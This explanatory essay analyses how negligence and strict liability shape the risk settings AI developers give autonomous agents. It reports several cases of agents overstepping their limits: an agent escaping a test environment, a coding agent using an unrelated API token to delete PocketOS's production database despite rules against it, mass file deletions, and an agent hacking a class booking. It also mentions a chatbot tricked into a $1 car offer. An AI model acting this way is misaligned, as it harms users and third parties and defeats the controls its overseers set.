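# How Legal Liability Affects the Risks That AI Developers Let Autonomous Agents Take

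## What does an AI agent's risk appetite consist of, and who sets it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions on someone's behalf. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent with a payment card can also buy the ticket. Companies now sell agents that write and run software, manage cloud servers, answer email and shop. Their mistakes have effects outside the conversation, such as deleted files, wasted money or break-ins. OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a test environment and intruded on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*.

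An AI agent's willingness to take risks depends on a series of design decisions shared among several companies, not on a single setting. Developers know before they release an agent that liability law will determine who bears the loss if it causes harm. The prospect of paying damages may lead them to build safer agents, build overly cautious ones, or add many warnings that protect only the company. Economists have a model of how this threat should change behaviour.

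### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists define agents by what they do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) apply the term to systems that are built on a language model and can plan and act toward a goal over many steps. They gave six such agents email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent disabled its whole email client, which a chatbot could only have suggested, because it had no tool for deleting an email that held a secret. It did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

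A delegated action is one that a person hands to an agent with some discretion over how to do it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks for two weeks in Bora Bora with beach time and "some cool experiences", and within an hour finds the trip booked and paid for. The request leaves most details open, including the budget, airline and cancellation terms. The agent is both useful and dangerous because it decides these details itself. In another of the paper's examples, a business owner lets the software handle sales, and it sells the product for half its value.

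The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, the deployer is the business that puts the agent into use, and the user is the person who gives it a task. One party can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a freelance programmer who buys a coding agent is both deployer and user. Many agents also have two developers, one for the model and one for the software around it.

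Lawyers use "agent" to mean a person or company with authority to act for another, called the principal. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law on the subject, both sides must consent, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. DeMott argues in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that software cannot qualify, because a legal agent must be a "person", such as a human or a company, able to hold rights and owe obligations. A program that makes deals is a tool of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, agency law treats the user as it would if any other tool had failed.

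DeMott wrote this in the mid-2000s about programs that traded within fixed constraints. The fax machine comparison may not extend to software that picks its own route to a goal, but the basic point has held up. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on AI and English private law, discussed in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The panel also took the view that AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. An AI agent therefore cannot pay damages or be deterred by them, so the law can make it more cautious only by influencing how the people and companies around it design it.

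Engineers may still have something to learn from agency law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that agency law and computer science both have good ways of handling vague instructions, but that computer science has neglected loyalty and third parties (the outsiders an agent deals with). Third parties matter a great deal for liability because they never agreed to the agent's risks.

### The design choices

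An agent's risk appetite is how much chance of harm its design accepts in return for getting tasks done. These choices fix it:

- Which tools and accounts the agent can reach. This caps the damage: an agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot delete a meeting, let alone a database. Shapira and colleagues gave theirs unrestricted command access, in some cases with administrator rights.
- When it must stop and ask a person.
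- How much it may spend, in money or in computing. Runaway use of resources was among the failures in the same study.
- Whether anyone can undo what it did. A deletion that takes effect after two days carries much less risk than one that takes effect at once.
- What it refuses to do, even on request.
- How the developer tests it, and against what.
- When the developer releases it, to whom, and with which settings switched on.

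Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how these elements fit together and how many parties set them. It used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, a second automatic check that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking. Some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside site, stay blocked unless the user leaves the mode or runs the command personally. Anthropic tested the system on its own staff's work and with outside attackers, switched it on for individual and team plans in August 2026, and gave large corporate customers longer to decide.

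The developer picks the default, which most people probably keep, but customers can override it. A customer's administrator can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. Otherwise, a user can change modes with a keystroke. Before the change, 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

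### Acting harmfully and failing to act

Each of these choices balances the risk that the agent does something harmful against the risk that it fails to do something useful. It can fail by stopping, refusing, or interrupting its user so often that the user gives up on it. Reducing one risk usually increases the other.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code. To find out how carefully people check before approving, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked through coding sessions without knowing what it measured. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about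 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. An engineer looking after a live database would presumably do better than 13.6%, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The other error is harder to see in these figures. Users of auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, but they may differ from other users in ways that explain some of the difference. At one customer, about a tenth of sessions included a blocked command, but that figure does not separate dangerous commands from harmless ones.

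Still, if the result holds even roughly, a design that constantly asks permission is slow and not very safe. It does reliably produce a record that a human clicked "yes", and a company worried about lawsuits might value that record even if the requests do little for safety.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Two people can agree on the odds and on what is at stake and still choose differently. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, three linked papers that OpenAI helped to fund, call this difference a risk attitude. Standard decision theory leaves no room for it. The theory ranks an action A by its expected utility, which is the value u of the outcome in each possible state of the world S, weighted by that state's probability p:

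EU(A) = Σ u(A | Sᵢ) · p(Sᵢ)

A coin toss that gains 10 units of utility or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does a toss that gains 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. An agent that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between them, but hardly any person would be. Most people are somewhat risk-averse in most situations, so such an agent would take gambles on their behalf that they would turn down.

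Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, as a personal assistant might. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude, and the user at most chooses from a menu, as savers pick a conservative or an aggressive fund. They also describe five arrangements between complete deference to the user and a single fixed profile for everyone, including deference within limits, defaults that adjust partway toward the user, and profiles that grow more cautious as the stakes rise. The third paper gives two reasons to doubt that close copying is practical. People's answers to hypothetical gambles are a poor guide to what they do, and the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

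Developers have legal reasons to care who sets an agent's risk appetite. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect responsibility to depend on whether the developer or user intended the act, could have foreseen it and could have controlled it, and they expect a patchwork of rulings for some time. They contrast two cases. In one, a user tricked a car dealership's chatbot into offering a new Chevrolet for $1, and the dealership did not have to honour the offer. In the other, Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund against the airline's policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the UK panel's more recent view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input.

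Protecting a developer's reputation can conflict with following legal advice. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a disclaimer might have saved Air Canada the refund, but it would have told customers not to trust the chatbot. Developers also have a moral duty of care to test the agent thoroughly, publish its track record, and protect users from unreasonable risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn against asking a user to approve a plan at the last second to shed liability, because a user without enough time or information can't really endorse the plan.

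The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a developer who doesn't know the user's attitude to risk should err toward caution. A carpool driver, for example, needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because of fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues are not convinced. An over-cautious financial agent deprives its client of gains. Lost gains are losses too, and giving them less weight is already risk-averse. That seems right where the same person stands to win and lose. It is much less persuasive where the user gets the benefit and a stranger bears the loss, which is the situation that liability law mostly exists for.

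They recommend that developers limit agents' risk-taking, which they say protects both users and developers. But they also expect that if agents copied their users very closely, courts might treat the agents as the users' proxies and hold developers less responsible. A developer who cared only about legal exposure could then have a reason to remove the limits.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting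 a storage volume, using an API token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything else as well. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The next morning customers turned up to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Cursor and PocketOS had each given the agent written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced them. Accounts differ on what the token allowed. Crane maintains that every token from Railway, the cloud provider, carried full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but that PocketOS's had the widest scope and Railway's set-up process had not made the difference obvious.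 Neither side disputes that deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while those sent by a program took effect immediately.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility, and contacted a lawyer. Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) reported that many people online blamed Crane. The agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, is weak evidence of why the deletion happened because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation.

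Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions sent by programs by 48 hours too. Railway had not built or deployed the agent, but its change makes this kind of accident reversible whichever agent causes it. A liability rule aimed only at AI companies would not have prompted that fix. PocketOS was not the last such case. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

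### A deletion that harms a stranger

PocketOS had chosen its suppliers and could turn to its contracts with them. In the following hypothetical case, the harmed company has no such contracts. A retailer buys an AI agent from a developer to manage its cloud servers, and its IT manager tells the agent to cut the cloud bill. The agent finds a large storage volume that nobody has opened for months, classes it as waste and permanently deletes it. The volume held the only copy of a courier company's delivery records, which had been in the retailer's account since a joint project. The retailer's login permitted the deletion, and the agent's design did not require it to ask first. The courier company has no contract with the developer, and none with the retailer that covers the storage. It must rebuild its records at its own expense, and it loses customers in the meantime.

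The courier company's claim would be in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy. The usual remedy is damages, meaning money the wrongdoer pays the victim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists its usual requirements in English law: a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Here the parties would argue over whether a careful developer would have made the agent ask before deleting, and whether a careful retailer would have given it that login.

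Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care, so the courier company could win without showing that anyone was careless. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. It is often strict, though not in every respect, and the courier company would have to show that the agent counts as a product and was defective.

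Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else. In the standard case, described in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. If a technician on the retailer's staff had carelessly wiped the courier company's records, the retailer would have to pay. An AI agent is not a person and cannot commit a tort, so the courier company would have to show that a person or company had itself committed a wrong, or persuade a court to treat the software like an employee.

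## How does the threat of paying damages change a developer's choice in theory?

Long before the courier company lost its records, the developer of the cloud-bill agent had decided how often the agent would stop and ask. With a little arithmetic, the economists' model of accident law can show how much more often an agent will ask if its developer expects to pay for such losses, and when it will ask too often.

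### The Hand test

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, should have kept someone on board. In January 1944 the barge, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge and sank it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

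Judge Learned Hand's answer depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The probability of an accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L) rise when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. The burden of keeping an attendant aboard (B) also matters, because attendants have to go ashore sometimes and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand applied the test to the party that had lost its barge, so it covers victims as well as the people who harm them.

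Economists usually apply it one step at a time. The next precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it removes.

### Shavell's accident model

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell built the standard model of how liability changes behaviour. In the version that Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out, someone spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The cost to society is

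x + p(x) · h

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. That is seldom the level with the fewest accidents. In one of Shavell's examples an accident costs 100. Its probability is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. The totals are 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is best, because going from moderate to high costs another 3 and prevents only 2 of harm.

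People who owe nothing for accidents take no care. Under strict liability they bear the whole sum themselves, so they choose moderate care. They also choose moderate care under negligence if courts set due care at that level, because they then spend 3 and owe nothing. Taking no care would expose them to 15, and high care would cost 3 more without reducing what they owe. Courts need to know much more to apply negligence, though, because they need the cost and effect of each precaution as well as the size of the loss, which is all they need for strict liability.

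Everyone in the basic model is rational, can pay what they owe, and considers a 10% chance of owing $100,000 just as bad as owing $10,000 for certain.

### The cloud-bill agent in numbers

Suppose the developer can ship the agent with one of three settings: act freely, ask before irreversible steps such as permanent deletions, or ask before every step. The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars per million tasks and leave out the developer's running costs. The harm falls on outsiders such as the courier company, and the developer earns 30% of what the agent is worth to its users.

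| Setting | Value to users | Harm to others | Value minus harm | Developer's 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Asks before irreversible steps | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 2.85 |
| Asks before every step | 6 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

The middle setting is best for society, and the Hand test gives the same result. Moving from free action to the middle setting leaves users 0.5 worse off and outsiders 3 better off, so a careful developer would do it. Moving from the middle setting to constant asking would leave users 3.5 worse off and outsiders only 0.8 better off.

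The developer, however, cares about its own earnings after damages:

| Setting | No liability | Pays 2% of harm | Pays all harm | Pays double | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | **3** | **2.92** | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Asks before irreversible steps | 2.85 | 2.83 | **1.85** | 0.85 | **2.85** |
| Asks before every step | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.6 | **1.4** | 1.8 |

With no liability, the developer lets the agent act freely, because asking would cost the developer 0.15 and gain it nothing. It makes the same choice if it pays for only 2% of the harm, perhaps because most victims never find out what deleted their files. If it pays for all the harm, it picks the middle setting. If it pays double, through punitive damages or legal fees and bad publicity, it makes the agent ask before every step. Society is then slightly worse off than with no liability (5.8 versus 6).

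In this example, the developer prefers the middle setting whenever it expects to pay between 5% and about 131% of the harm, so expected damages do not have to match the harm closely for it to choose that setting. Real agents have far more than three settings, and with finer steps between them, a smaller error in expected damages would change the choice.

The upper limit is low because the developer would pay for all the harm but earns less than a third of the benefit. Constant asking reduces the agent's value to users by 3.5, but reduces the developer's earnings by only 1.05. If the developer earned everything the agent was worth to users, it would keep the middle setting until it had to pay more than four times the harm. If it earned only 20%, it would choose constant asking even when damages equaled the harm, because its profit would be 1 instead of 0.9. So a developer that doesn't capture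 all the benefits can be too cautious even when courts set damages correctly.

Firms in Shavell's model mostly avoid this problem because they compete on price and informed customers can choose between them. A developer whose agent asked at every step would save 0.8 in damages and could cut its price by that much, but its users would lose 3.5 and go to a rival. Competition doesn't correct the problem if customers can't judge an agent's settings before they buy, or for benefits that go to people who pay nothing, such as users of free software that an agent has repaired.

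Other pressures encourage developers to take risks. Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers of the most advanced AI are racing for market share and are often overconfident. A developer that valued each dollar of sales at two dollars, because early customers tend to stay, would let its agent act freely until it expected to pay for 10% of the harm, rather than 5%. Double damages would not be enough to make it have the agent ask constantly for permission.

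The figures in the negligence column apply if courts treat the middle setting as due care. If the developer chose free action, it would then owe damages of 4, more than it earns. With the middle setting, it owes nothing and keeps the full 2.85. It therefore chooses the same design as under strict liability, but the courier company and others like it bear the remaining harm of 1 because nobody was careless.

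### How much people use the agent

Care level is how carefully someone does something, and activity level is how much of it they do. For a driver, slowing down for bends is a matter of care level, and the number of miles driven is the activity level. Shavell introduced the distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which uses taxi drivers as one example. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still sometimes hit, so fares don't include the cost of those accidents, and people take too many taxis.

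If b(z) is the benefit of doing something z times, society wants to maximise

b(z) − z · (x + p(x) · h)

Under strict liability, people stop repeating an activity when doing it once more is worth less to them than the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, which is also best for society. Under negligence, careful people pay only the cost of care, x, so they repeat the activity more often. In Shavell's example, each dog walk costs 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm. A third walk is worth 9 to the owner. A careful owner under negligence takes it because he pays only 3, although it costs society 13.

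For companies, the effect works through prices. In an example from Shavell, a product costs 12 to make with proper care and causes expected harm of 3 to strangers. In a competitive market it sells for 12 under negligence, because a careful company doesn't pay for the harm, and for 15 under strict liability, because it does. A customer who values the product at 13 buys it only under negligence, and the purchase leaves society worse off by 2.

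An AI agent's activity level is the number and kind of tasks it does. Suppose the developer also sells the cloud-bill agent for clearing out storage that many companies share. Even at the best setting, this use produces value of 9.5 and harm of 10, so the developer should not offer it. The developer would earn 2.85 under negligence, because it takes due care and owes nothing, but would lose 7.15 under strict liability. Raising the price could not prevent that loss, because users would pay at most 9.5 and the developer would owe 10 in damages.

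Courts could, in principle, find the use itself negligent. Shavell cites a passage in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which merely driving down a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent, however good the driving. But courts seldom reason this way, because they would have to work out what the activity was worth and how much of it went on, and they never hold a company negligent just for producing too much. The 1980 article offers a partial remedy in which courts demand somewhat more care than would otherwise be ideal, making the activity more expensive and so discouraging some of it.

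Strict liability can drive a worthwhile product off the market. Suppose an agent that manages servers for small clinics creates value of 9.5 and does harm of 3 at the best setting. Society gains 6.5, but a developer that receives 30% of the value earns 2.85 and pays 3 in damages. To break even, it has to raise its share to just under 32%, which would still leave the clinics far better off than without the agent. In Shavell's competitive market, prices rise by themselves. In a real market, the developer may be unable to raise its price because a rival has too little money to pay damages and so doesn't charge for them, or because customers underrate what the agent does for them. It may then withdraw the agent. A negligence rule would keep the agent on sale, but other users of the same cloud would bear the loss of 3.

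Which mistake matters more depends on how much harm remains after reasonable care. A negligence rule gives up little when that harm is small, as with mowing a lawn, but the case for strict liability is strong when it is large, as with blasting. For strict liability, courts generally also require that the activity be uncommon, a condition Shavell (2018) rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. For AI agents, this condition would make strict liability harder to get as agents take on more tasks, even though the total harm that remains despite developers' care grows.

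### An uncertain standard of care

The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows exactly what a court would consider careful. In practice, the developer has to choose the settings before finding out whether a court would consider them careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, that this uncertainty can lead to either too much care or too little. They also addressed the subject in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

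Let r be how risky a design is, G(r) the developer's gain from it, H(r) the expected harm, and F(r) the chance that a court finds the design careless. (These letters replace the paper's own, which clash with Hand's.) The developer maximises

G(r) − F(r) · H(r)

Suppose also that the developer captures the whole benefit of its design. At the socially best level r*, where a little more risk adds as much gain as harm, the developer's profit changes with r at the rate

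[1 − F(r*)] · H′(r*) − F′(r*) · H(r*)

If this is positive, the developer does better by taking more risk than it should. The term [1 − F(r*)] · H′(r*) pushes the developer toward carelessness, because the developer may escape liability and so discounts any extra harm by the chance of never paying. The term F′(r*) · H(r*) pushes it toward over-caution, because a slightly safer design slightly lowers the chance that the developer must pay for *all* the harm, including harm that even a perfect design would not have prevented.

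Developers tend to be too cautious when a small improvement in a design greatly changes the odds in court and good designs still do a fair amount of harm. They tend to be too careless when verdicts are so erratic that more care barely helps, or when the best design leaves almost no risk.

Three settings are too coarse to show the over-caution in the cloud-bill case, so this example adds a fourth, in which the agent also asks before it changes any file that it did not create. Users value this setting at 9 and the harm falls to 0.9, so its net value to society is 8.1, which is lower than the middle setting's. Suppose courts would call the middle setting careless half the time and the new one a tenth of the time. After expected damages, the developer gets 2.85 − 0.5 = 2.35 from the middle setting and 2.7 − 0.09 = 2.61 from the new one, so it ships the more cautious agent. Under strict liability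 it would narrowly prefer the middle setting, at 1.85 against 1.8.

Uncertainty about how courts will rule can also make it more profitable to let an agent act freely. If victims of a freely acting agent won only 3% of their cases, the developer would expect to keep 2.88, which is more than it could earn from the middle setting even if no court ever found it at fault.

Court errors can lead injurers to take too much care even when courts are not biased. Shavell gives an example in which moderate care costs 3, high care costs 5 and moderate care is best. Courts mistake the level of care for the next one up a third of the time and for the next one down a third of the time, where those levels exist, and they are off by two levels 5% of the time. Including mistaken liability, moderate care then costs the injurer 6.3 on average and high care costs 5.45, so the injurer takes high care. Shavell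 expects a similar effect where people operate machines that sometimes behave erratically, which seems to describe current AI agents.

Grady and Kahan raise a serious objection to this account of over-caution, which Schwartz (1998) describes in the encyclopedia entry *Legal Error*. They assume that a careless party pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a cricket ground's fence should be ten feet high, but courts wrongly insist on eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence would pay only for damage from balls that flew between ten and eleven feet. That damage would cost less than the extra foot of fence, so the owner doesn't raise it. Errors can then lead to too little care but not to too much. In Calfee and Craswell's own equations, too, the pull toward over-caution disappears when damages cover only the extra harm.

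Schwartz suspects that courts limit damages to the harm that care would have prevented when they can identify it, and otherwise make the careless party pay for everything. That harm may be hard to identify with AI agents. Most of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through, so a developer can argue that the retailer's manager would have approved the deletion anyway. Schwartz also found no evidence of how often courts get the standard wrong, so we can't tell from theory alone whether developers will take too much care or too little.

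Uncertainty also affects which precautions developers choose. Shavell describes a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because the printout will convince a court. An AI developer might value a record of the user's approval for the same reason. Under negligence, people give too little attention to precautions that courts can't observe, such as checking the mirror while driving. A company unsure what courts will expect may do too much safety research. But one that thinks courts will never learn of a possible improvement may avoid looking for it, since starting the research would create evidence that the improvement was possible.

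Strict liability removes the dispute over whether the developer took enough care, but the developer still has a reason to avoid paying damages. *Precaution v. avoidance* finds negligence superior to strict liability when injurers can spend money on avoiding liability as well as on care. The cloud-bill example suggests why. At the middle setting, a strictly liable developer still owes 1 per million tasks and would gain by making deletions harder to trace. Under negligence, a developer that has met a clear standard of due care owes nothing, so it has no such incentive.

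### Victims and users who could have been more careful

The courier company could have kept a second copy of its records, and the retailer could have given the agent a login that did not permit deletion. Strict liability weakens the motive to take either precaution, because someone who expects full compensation loses nothing when an accident happens.

Shavell gives a numerical example of this too. An accident costs 100, care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2, and the probability of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. The total cost is lowest, at 11, when both take care. Under plain strict liability, only the injurer takes care, because the victim expects full compensation, and the total is 13. Victims have more reason to take care where compensation is incomplete. The courier company, for example, would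 still want to avoid weeks of disruption, whatever a court later awarded.

The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation for careless victims, as Hand's court did with the barge owner. This gives victims a reason to take care, but not to limit their activity. A courier company that took every expected precaution would still have no reason to keep fewer records in other people's accounts. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm gets both sides' activity right in general. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, but liability only divides the loss between them. A fine paid to the state, with victims left to bear their own losses, could in theory make both sides bear it in full.

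Penalising careless victims also pushes the injurer toward less care because, as Calfee and Craswell point out, it gives the injurer another chance of not paying that is unrelated to its own conduct.

Developers can become over-cautious if they must pay for harm that careless users could have prevented. In Shavell's example, if a water heater manufacturer pays for every burst tank, owners may not bother to drain the tank or look for leaks, and the manufacturer adds expensive safety features to compensate. Similarly, an AI developer that paid for every deletion by its agent, however much access the user had given it, might make the agent ask for confirmation more often, even for customers who had set their permissions sensibly.

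Shavell compares two products to show when strict liability or negligence works better. Strict liability is preferable for microwave ovens because buyers know little about radiation and can do little about it, and courts would struggle to judge the possible designs. Negligence is preferable for commercial freezers because business buyers know that freezers fail, and they control the maintenance and how much food they store.

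For the courier company, the cloud-bill agent is like the oven, since the company had no say in the agent's design and may not have known that it existed. The retailer is more like the freezer buyer, since it can compare agents before buying one and controls the login and the number of tasks. These differences favour strict liability for harm to outsiders and negligence for harm to business customers, provided that the retailer also has to pay something when its own login allowed the deletion.

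## What must a victim prove to win a negligence claim against a developer?

The courier company would have to prove several things in court, and could fail on any of them, before a careless developer had to pay for the harm as the cloud-bill arithmetic assumed. In England, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer fell below the required standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. American courts require much the same proof, but a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless, while in England a judge does.

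The courier company may find it harder to show that negligence law covers its losses than to prove that the developer was careless. It lost information and customers, and negligence law gives much weaker protection against such losses than against physical injury or damage to physical property.

### Who owes a duty to whom

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. US law imposes one on almost anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US today.

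English courts extend duties of care gradually, by analogy with earlier cases. Few AI cases have reached them, so the fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that courts have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that deal with each other, and negligence to govern most of the rest. It also thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, so a claimant has to identify a careless person or company.

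The parties most likely to be liable are those closest to the task. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. In most circumstances, the maker of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. People use such models in so many ways that a claimant may struggle to show that the maker should have foreseen a particular use. By contrast, the maker of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to spot.

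An agent sold for managing cloud servers has a narrow use, and its most obvious risk is deleting the wrong storage. A victim therefore has a stronger negligence claim against the agent's developer than against the company that supplied the underlying model. The victim also has a strong claim against the retailer that provided a login that allowed deletion.

The position is less clear for a general-purpose agent that books travel one day and manages servers the next. The panel also considered it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The two conclusions are consistent if foreseeability depends on the agent's act rather than the customer's project. Developers know by now that agents delete things they shouldn't, even if they can't list everything customers will ask a general agent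 to do. No English court has yet decided whether this reading is right.

In cases of deliberate misuse, the panel compared the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for stabbings. It said a developer could still be liable for releasing an obviously dangerous system without suitable safeguards, but it expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model can do far more damage than a misused knife.

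### Losses that are only financial

In both countries, courts usually refuse damages in negligence for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat lost the use of it. The US Supreme Court refused them compensation because the boat belonged to someone else. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty to be careful.

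Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That fear is reasonable for AI agents. If an agent took a large cloud provider offline for a day, every shop whose website went down would have a claim, and their suppliers might too.

The law makes exceptions for people who have dealt with each other. For these, English law generally requires a "special relationship" in which one side has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the panel's January 2026 draft. The retailer might have assumed such responsibility when it kept the records after the joint project, but the developer had never heard of the courier company.

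The courier company would therefore want to argue that the developer's agent damaged its property. The disks belong to the cloud provider and still work, so the company would have to argue that the data itself is property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court allowed a claim for wrongful taking of electronic records, just as it would for paper records. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal decided that nobody can physically possess a database, so a supplier could not keep a customer's database until the customer paid. Neither case was about negligence, but they suggest that the courier company would have a better chance in New York than in England.

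Much of what agents do wrong involves no property. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a worse case, in which a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a customer. Under the orthodox rule, the developer owes that customer nothing, even if it tested the agent carelessly.

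Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap, without abolishing the rule, by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. A 2023 New York decision, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, gives this some support. The court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligent supervision of an employee, because the bank should have known from his past behaviour that he might defraud someone. A developer is arguably more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee.

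No court has yet adopted the proposal for AI agents, which weakens developers' incentive to take care. In the cloud-bill example, which uses invented figures, a developer that expected to pay for less than 5% of the harm let the agent act freely. The financial-loss rule could easily bring a developer's expected payments below 5%.

### What counts as careful in a young industry

If the court accepts that the developer owed a duty, the courier company must then show what a careful developer would have done differently. The logic is Hand's comparison of burden and risk, but courts seldom have the numbers for it, so they look at what other companies do. According to a US report on tort law quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2024), developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they omit leading safety practices, such as attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

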